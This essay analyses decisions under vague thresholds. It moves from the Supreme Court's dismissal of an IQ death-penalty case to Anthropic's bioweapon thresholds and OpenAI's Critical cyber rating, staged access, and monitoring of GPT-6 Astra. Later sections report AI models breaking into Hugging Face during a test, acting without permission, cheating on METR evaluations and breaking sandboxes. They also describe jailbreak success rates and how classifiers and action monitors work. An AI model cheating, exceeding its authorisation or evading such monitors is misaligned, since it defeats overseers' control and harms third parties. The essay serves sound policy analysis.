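The Supreme Court had already sent the case back once, in 2024, asking the Eleventh Circuit whether it had relied only on the lower end of the lowest score's error range or on a "holistic" reading of all the evidence. The Eleventh Circuit answered that its approach was holistic, and Alabama appealed again. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores.

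On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The unsigned decision is one sentence long and gives no reason. The dismissal leaves in place the ruling that blocks Smith's execution, as the ABA Journal reported.

Of the justices who voted to dismiss, only Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained why. Her main reason was that nobody in the case had asked for one particular method. Alabama disclaimed any single mechanical rule, and Smith accepted that a court could consider a composite if someone presented one. Alabama had also never argued in the lower courts that they must combine the scores, and no expert had combined them, so the justices had no evidence for comparing the methods. She added that the lower courts were not divided on the question. Smith's lawyers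 had found only 43 cases since *Hall* in which courts evaluated more than one score.

Alito counted 56, including some that the lawyers had listed separately because they were decided on other grounds or arose at a different stage. He also cited a federal appeals judge who had written of a "need for clarity" less than two weeks earlier. He thought the legal briefs had given the court enough to say at least which methods were unsound. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the parts of the dissent in which Alito called for guidance and listed three reasonable methods, but not the part in which he called the lower courts' analysis of Smith's scores unsound. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of it and argued in his own dissent that the court should overrule *Atkins* because the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments was about methods of punishment.

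### Fixed rules and holistic judgement

Alito's case for a clearer rule is partly about fairness between prisoners. Without one, he wrote, trials will become battles between experts, and whether a defendant lives or dies will depend on which expert the judge believes. The district court had said nearly the same about Smith's case. Two men with identical scores and similar lives could get different verdicts from different judges or in different states. The difference between states is the main worry in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life-or-Death Decision* (2026).

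A fixed rule is also easier to check. An appeals court can recalculate a median in a minute, but it can overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if the finding is clearly wrong. In a case as close as Smith's, it would probably uphold either finding.

The rule would be consistent but not necessarily accurate. Florida treated everyone with a score of 71 alike and would have executed some people whose true IQ was below 70. A judge who considers all the evidence can notice that a test went badly or that someone with a score of 73 has never managed to live alone. Alito's list also allows some judgment, since his third method lets an expert assess where a defendant's scores tend to cluster. Sotomayor pointed out that this would hardly end disputes between experts.

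The choice of rule also determines who bears the risk of error. Requiring a prisoner to prove that he is more likely than not disabled treats executing a disabled man and sparing one who isn't disabled as equally bad mistakes. Someone who thought the first mistake was four times as bad would spare any prisoner with more than a 20% chance of being disabled. *Hall* prevents states from rejecting borderline claims on a score alone, which shifts some of the risk without changing the burden of proof.

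A state could combine the two approaches by requiring experts to report a composite, its range and the correlations behind it, and requiring the judge to explain any departure from the composite. This would still involve judgement, but an appeals court could see where it was used and how much it mattered. The dismissal does not prevent a state from trying this.

The dismissal also leaves open whether a state could go further and count only the highest score, and whether evidence about daily life can help prove the first part of the definition. The court may also overrule *Atkins* itself someday. In Smith's case, the federal government asked it to overrule *Hall* and *Moore*, and Alito warned that more such requests would follow. Without *Atkins*, states could return to the 1989 arrangement, in which a jury weighed the degree of a defendant's disability and could still sentence him to death.

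## Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold and the models near it

The courts in Joseph Smith's case had a numerical threshold and an estimate of the error in each score. Anthropic has neither when it judges whether a Claude model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its threshold is a sentence in a policy document, and applying it depends on how one interprets the word "significantly".

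### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. At the time, AI models could do little except chat, and nobody knew exactly which dangers later models would bring, so the company promised stricter safeguards only for models that crossed a capability threshold. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 reflected the industry's best practice at the time, ASL-3 was stricter, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

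Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets a weapons threshold. A model crosses it if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that might cause a catastrophe.

ASL-3 guards against two routes to misuse. The first is a user talking the model into helping, so separate AI programs called classifiers read the requests and answers and block anything that looks like weapons work. Anthropic also planned slower checks on past conversations, a rapid response when someone found a way around the classifiers, and exemptions for users it had vetted. The second route is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers, so ASL-3 also includes tighter computer security.

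In the post that announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) listed four purposes that it had hoped the policy would serve:

1. Its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so build them faster.
2. Other AI companies would adopt similar policies.
3. A model that crossed a threshold would provide evidence for persuading other companies and governments to act.
4. By the time the necessary safeguards were beyond any single company, governments would see the danger and help.

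A rough threshold is enough to motivate a company's own staff. Persuading a rival or a government takes a verdict that outsiders believe.

The first version tried to allow for error by specifying tests in advance and calling for a sixfold buffer of further scaling between a model and the threshold. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the preset tests and the sixfold figure with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold.

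### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Under version 2.0, a model in the grey zone got the stricter safeguards unless Anthropic could show that it didn't need them. Alabama, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the prisoner.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold, though its tests did not establish that it had. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes about ten kinds of test, including trials of how much the model helped people with acquiring a bioweapon, long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous help. The company released the model under ASL-3.

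To rule out that Opus 4 had reached the biological-weapons threshold, Anthropic would have needed good evidence of what the model could not do for a determined novice. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to match a real attacker's effort and to estimate how further development would change the model's performance. A model that fails quick tests of biological knowledge can give little help with a weapon, so failure is good evidence of safety. By 2026, according to Anthropic, its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because a novice with all the right answers may still be unable to grow a virus. But once a model passes, evidence that it is safe has to come from much slower tests, such as trials in which novices attempt the laboratory work.

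Precautionary classification means treating a model as above a threshold because the tests cannot show that it is below. It makes sense because unnecessary safeguards do little harm compared with missing ones, which is also why a doctor can give a self-help workbook to someone who probably isn't depressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding ASL-3 safeguards does 1 point of harm if the model is harmless and 99 points of good if it is dangerous. Pauker and Kassirer's formula then gives a decision threshold of 1/(99 + 1), so Anthropic should add the safeguards if there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, which fits a low decision threshold, although version 3.0 of the policy does not include a probability.

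The ASL-3 label doesn't show why Anthropic applied it. A model that clearly could help a novice build a biological weapon would get the same label as one that had only passed too many tests for Anthropic to rule that out.

The safeguards also changed that month. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal trick for getting past the filters was more likely than theft to cause this. That is a sensible view of the threat from novices, but the change slightly weakened the ASL-3 requirements in the same month that Anthropic applied them to Opus 4.

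### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but reported that the results were still ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but its description fits one that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a laboratory procedure with or without help from AI models. The success rate was 5.2% with AI help and 6.6% without.

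If the two groups were about the same size, about four people succeeded with AI and five without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. The success rates show that the procedure was hard for novices with or without AI, but they are too imprecise to show much about whether AI helped.

The individual tasks in the procedure are more informative, because many more people succeeded at some of them. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around this estimate ran from 0.74 (a chance of success about a quarter lower with AI) to 2.62 (a chance more than twice as high).

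Anthropic could conclude that the models were below or above the threshold only if the whole interval were on one side of it, which isn't the case for any threshold between 0.74 and 2.62. Someone who thought that only a threefold improvement counted as significant help could find the trial reassuring, but the policy doesn't give a number. Even if a much larger trial narrowed the interval to between 1.3 and 1.5, people would still argue about whether a 1.4-fold improvement was significant.

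The uncertainty also grows when a job has several steps. If the same ratio applied to each of three steps, and success at one step didn't affect the next, the best estimate for the whole job would be 1.4³, or about 2.7 times the chance of success without AI. The interval would run from about 0.4 to 18.

The novices had used AI models from mid-2025, which were old by the time the results appeared. Anthropic says studies like this take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A trial of a hypertension drug doesn't have this problem, because the drug doesn't change during the trial.

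### Version 3.0 and Risk Reports

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. In the accompanying post, Anthropic admitted that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity", because it could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low but could not argue strongly that it was high either.

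Anthropic had handled the ambiguity internally by adding the safeguards anyway. It found this approach much less useful for persuading others, because "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for asking rivals or governments to act. That explanation is plausible, but the same post says governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and Anthropic gives no evidence that a clear result would have changed their minds.

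The new policy moves the emphasis from single verdicts to Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and some that only staff can use. It describes the models' dangerous capabilities, how someone might exploit them, what the safeguards achieve and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Similarly, the DSM committee proposes putting a severity rating next to a patient's diagnosis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, grades its claims about misaligned models in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely".

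The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what happens to the models. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must also approve the report. Anthropic promised outside review only for reports that cover exceptionally capable models and leave out important information, though it said it would work towards outside review of more reports. It also concedes a weakness in the whole approach, since developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good safety argument.

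### The end of the pledge to pause

Until 2026 Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that under the new version Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

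Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, one if it has a clear lead and the other if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up research. A model that crossed only a biological-weapons threshold would not trigger either promise.

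In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, a post on his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly. But he thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a companion post, *Dive Into The Details*, he writes that nothing in version 3.0 is a commitment. He also relays an objection from the commentator aysja that if Anthropic does not trust its own measurements of the abilities that might require a pause, that is itself a warning sign.

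A vague threshold makes a promise easier to drop, since nobody can point to the day the company should have stopped. The same uncertainty had led Anthropic to add safeguards in 2025, and critics can fairly ask why it now counted against a pause. One answer is that pausing sacrifices far more than filtering. If a pause lost 50 points instead of 1 and still saved 99, the decision threshold in the earlier example would rise from 1% to 50/149, or about 34%. But a company that relied on this reasoning should say roughly how likely it thinks the danger is, and version 3.0 doesn't require that.

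A sharper threshold might not have saved the pledge, because Anthropic's argument about competitors would apply equally to a model that had clearly crossed the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, maintains that such specific commitments were a mistake and that public goals work better. Five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic responded to readers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. Readers can learn something about the company's intentions from this statement, but they cannot use it to check whether Anthropic has kept its word.

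In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safeguards, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. It is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a pledge, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the old policy could have required.

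Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it had met a different threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, as the policy allows, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had calculated from the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report that AI had made progress 1.97 times as fast, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

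Meeting this threshold matters for the promises to delay because Anthropic uses it to decide which models are "highly capable". But the first promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and Amodei says only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

### CB-1, CB-2 and a rewritten threshold

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents that accompany new models, apply two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the threshold for helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and much more capable teams. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1 by April.

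In June, Anthropic treated its next big model, Mythos 5, as above CB-1 and below CB-2, but called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same verdicts for Opus 5 in July and for Mythos 5.1 in September, when it again expressed some uncertainty about CB-2.

Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold shortly before the Mythos 5 verdict, in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. It kept the new wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

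| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) and 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might use the model | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model would do for them | Help significantly | Replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
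| Harm the weapon could do | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version of the threshold requires less severe harm but a greater contribution from the model. The second change matters for Mythos 5, because Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording, that would have been close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold, but not a full one, because the sentence doesn't mention weapons far worse than COVID-19. Under the May wording, a model can help an expert team a great deal and stay below the threshold as long as it can't replace the rarest experts.

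Anthropic says it changed the wording to match the threat it was worried about. There is a good case for this, because "significantly help" could include saving a team of experts a few weeks of research. But the timing is awkward, and a company that rewrites its threshold just before a model approaches it should add a paragraph giving the verdict under both versions.

### How far below CB-2?

The most recent verdict concerns Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card's description of an exercise in which people used the model for tasks about rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants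 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model searched the literature and analysed data well, but it often overestimated how new an idea was and cited research that was only loosely relevant. It apparently saved a lot of time on plans that probably wouldn't have worked. This supports Anthropic's finding that the model cannot replace a leading specialist, who is valuable partly for knowing which plans will fail.

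Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what score would have changed it. If Anthropic doesn't set that score in advance, each new model can do slightly better than the last without any of them seeming to cross the threshold. The cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-9 may be too high or too low for many decisions, but a doctor knows when a patient has reached it.

Outside reviewers have also questioned the tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the CB-2 verdict depended heavily on labour-intensive exercises. The newest automated test for CB-2 the reviewers knew of dated from May, three months and several models earlier. They called for new tests and independent assessment.

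*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model has removed particular obstacles to making a weapon. The post points out that Anthropic already adds safeguards for CB-2 although it judges that its models have not crossed it, so the real decisions concern models between the two thresholds. As with veterans' disability ratings, more levels would mean more borderline cases, but a mistake at any one level would matter less.

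### The cost to biologists

The safeguards also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic offers the model behind Mythos 5 to the general public as Fable 5, with stricter filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed these filters in August because they were stopping too much harmless work, reducing the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 continued to refuse work that could serve either medicine or weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

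Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5 answers those requests instead, and organisations can apply to use Mythos with fewer restrictions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced biologists without improving safety.

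## OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra and its staged release

Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public with strict filters and to approved organisations with looser ones. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Two days earlier, it had given Astra the highest rating in its frontier safety framework because the model could break into computer systems.

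### From four levels to two

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023), staff were to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act without supervision. They were to rate it both without and with protections. OpenAI could release the model only if its rating with protections was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below.

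The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need protection against theft during development and safeguards before release, and Critical models also need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

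OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Under the 2023 rules it could release a model rated at either level, so the line between them didn't affect whether it could release a model. It kept the line between medium and high, which did affect this, as the High threshold. NICE similarly merged four levels of depression into two and kept a line where its first-choice treatments change.

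The new version also separates the verdict on whether the model has crossed a threshold from the verdict on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Each safeguard gets its own test and pass mark, but the framework contains no figure for how much overall risk may remain.

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the evidence on both points and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The group has limited independence because the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it.

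The cybersecurity thresholds changed between the two versions. In the table, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw to attack.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Without human help, develops demonstrations of valuable exploits against well-protected targets, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
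| Critical | Without human help, finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in all software projects, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | The same, but in "many" well-protected critical systems instead of all software |

No test could show that a model can break into all software, so changing "all" to "many" made the Critical threshold usable. The change also lowered the threshold and left the required number of systems undefined.

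### From GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software. The rating was a precaution, like Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had already said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also announced that forthcoming Codex releases would reach that level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*.

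OpenAI also rated later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported it as a finding about what Astra might be able to do, since OpenAI was still testing the model.

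OpenAI then gave its firm verdict on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

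Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It combined previously unknown flaws in the browser so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account complete control.

This is more direct evidence than Anthropic had about biological weapons. A working exploit demonstrates the ability itself, and testers can check it without months in a laboratory. OpenAI could therefore go from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days, while Anthropic remained uncertain about biology for much longer.

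OpenAI's published evidence is less conclusive about "many" systems, since it covers only one browser, one operating system and V8. OpenAI based its verdict on all its evidence together, so outsiders cannot tell which result was decisive, or how much worse Astra could have done and still been rated Critical. The rating meant delay and extra cost, which gave OpenAI some reason to avoid it, but OpenAI also advertised Astra's abilities to security companies.

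### Different access for different users

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, and ordinary paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Fuller access goes mainly through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had split Daybreak into two tiers in August (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

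| User | Access |
| --- | --- |
| Account that OpenAI considers higher risk | Astra, with refusals of a wider range of cybersecurity requests |
| Ordinary user | Astra, with refusals of advanced cybersecurity requests |
| Small group of testers | Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, from launch |
| Member of Daybreak Blue | Astra for defensive work, after the first testers |
| Member of Daybreak Red | More advanced or unreleased models for attacking systems with permission, to find their weak points |

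Staged access means releasing a model, or some of its abilities, to different users under different conditions. The 2023 framework already mentioned restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible way to lower its risk rating.

It is reasonable to give some users full access and refuse others, even though the model is equally capable in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full access does 1 point of good if the user is a defender and 999 points of harm if the user is an attacker. Access then does more good than harm only if the chance that the user is an attacker is below 1 in 1,000. An anonymous account with a 1 in 200 chance of being an attacker should be refused, while a hospital's security team with a 1 in 10,000 chance should get access.

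Identity checks and approval help OpenAI estimate that chance. They also make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Other safeguards reduce the harm an attacker could do with access. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers check for misuse that gets past the refusals. Staff can also investigate past conversations and close accounts.

A different monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for anything the user did not authorise. In ChatGPT, it may pause a task so the user can review the next step. When a company's own software uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops instead. Identity checks can't provide this protection, because a model could exceed its instructions even when the user is honest.

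### What staged access depends on

Attackers must not be able to get the restricted abilities through an ordinary account. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the classifiers might catch the ones the model doesn't refuse. Still, refusals alone would not keep a patient attacker out, so OpenAI also has to detect repeated attempts.

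OpenAI also has to keep vetting users after approving them, because a criminal could steal an approved user's password or an employee of an approved company could misuse its access. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model introduced in November, OpenAI added requirements for identity and account security and more frequent checks during risky work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. A larger programme helps more defenders but also creates more accounts that could be stolen or misused.

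All these controls depend on OpenAI keeping the model's weights private. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer monitor users, withdraw access or update safeguards on downloaded copies. They cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200. Theft of Astra's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them.

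Staged access can also put defenders at a disadvantage. TechCrunch reported that some security researchers complain Daybreak Blue is too restrictive for them to keep up with attackers who use open models without safeguards. Their complaint is stronger the closer those open models come to Astra's capabilities. Either way, access has benefits. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, and the owners of the affected software have fixed the flaws that OpenAI reported.

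The restrictions also affect people outside cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its monitors might interrupt unrelated work, including long tasks that a model carries out alone. As with the PHQ-9, even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. If 1 task in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor that stopped 90% of attacks and 1% of legitimate tasks would stop about 110 legitimate tasks for every attack it stopped. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted and planned to adjust the safeguards, but it did not give an error rate.

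### Did the Critical rating still matter?

Toh and Jain treat how capable a system may become and who may use it as separate questions. OpenAI's tiers determine who may use a system, and they could exist without a Critical rating. The company had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February, even though the earlier models were all rated High.

The possibility of a Critical rating nevertheless had consequences inside OpenAI. On 7 August the company listed the steps it was taking in response:

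- It introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and stronger protection for the model's weights.
- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.
- It monitored all uses in which Astra could take actions, including training and testing, and could interrupt risky ones.
- It planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

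Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue with affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

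How much the rating slowed training is less clear. In July, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the possible Critical rating as reasons for urgency. Some of the delay would probably have happened even if Astra had been clearly High.

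The rating also brought publicity. A Critical finding is easier to report than a result on ExploitBench, and with it OpenAI told other companies and governments that it thought a new kind of danger had arrived. Anthropic had found that "we cannot rule it out" was a weak basis for asking others to act. OpenAI's positive finding was a clearer warning, but the company still had to persuade people that its tests were sound.

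OpenAI began most of its internal changes before that finding, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating. By 1 September, it had announced the rating and, in the same post, declared the safeguards good enough for release. Approval depended on the judgement about safeguards, which is harder for outsiders to check than the rating. They can see that Astra refuses more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how much remaining risk would have led OpenAI to withhold it.

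### Would more levels be better?

Two levels are easier to understand than ten, and each has definite consequences. Having only two also makes some kinds of fudging harder. With ten levels, OpenAI could rate a model a seven instead of an eight without attracting much attention, but rating a Critical model as High would be much more noticeable. More levels would also need more tests and safeguard standards, and in 2025 the company had not yet specified the safeguard standard for Critical, one of the two levels it kept.

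Having few levels makes fudging easier to see, but it may also make fudging more tempting. When there are only two levels, more depends on each verdict, which increases the incentive to stay just below a threshold. The veterans' disability scale has the same problem at the large step from 70% to 100%.

The bands are also wide. High covers both GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI put there as a precaution, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released later with stronger safeguards. Models from the 5.6 family took part in the summer's unauthorised attacks, including the one on Hugging Face, so a serious incident happened one level below Critical. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack. If so, the failure was in the safeguards OpenAI used while testing a High model, and an extra level would have helped only if it had required stronger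 safeguards during testing.

OpenAI routinely applies the High label as a precaution, which makes it even less informative. Like Anthropic's ASL-3, the label doesn't show whether a model's dangerous abilities have been proven. OpenAI could keep both levels and publish with each rating whether it was precautionary, which results decided it, and what result would have changed it.

### The clause on rivals

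The consequences of a rating can also depend on what other companies do. Under the 2025 framework, if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

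If dangerous abilities are already freely available elsewhere, strict limits on OpenAI's model may inconvenience defenders without stopping many attackers. The clause allows for that, and the public announcement would let outsiders object. The condition about staying ahead of the rival on safety is weak protection, because a company can be slightly safer than a reckless competitor and still be reckless. Protection therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

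OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its September post on Astra. But rivals can influence a release even without it, because under the framework the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must publicly announce a formal adjustment under the clause, but it doesn't have to announce this ordinary judgement. Readers of a release decision would therefore need to know how much the group relied on the comparison with other companies' models.

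### A framework still under revision

The 2025 version called for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model further until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, it said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

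When OpenAI named Astra Critical on 1 September, it still used the 2025 wording of the threshold. In the same post, it described the safeguards it considered necessary for such a model, against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. If that description counts as the missing standard, OpenAI specified it in time for the release. But it had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls during August, so it had slowed development but not halted it. OpenAI could reply that Astra was not yet officially Critical in August.

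Later in September, OpenAI said it was also working on a framework for safety cases, the structured arguments it wants before further training of its most advanced models. Its *Safety* news page lists no post between 7 October and 9 November 2026 announcing a revised Preparedness Framework, though a revision could have appeared elsewhere.

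## Judging misbehaviour: cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical because of its capabilities. Later the same month, it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model had acted without permission. OpenAI's capability levels don't specify how much misbehaviour is acceptable. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards only as research topics, outside the areas OpenAI formally tracks.

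Someone has to decide which of a model's runs count as misbehaviour before anyone can say that it misbehaves too often. In June 2026, that decision changed one measurement of an OpenAI model by a factor of more than 20.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was trying to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The time horizon measures capability as the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually at more of the shorter ones. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

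METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate at each task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

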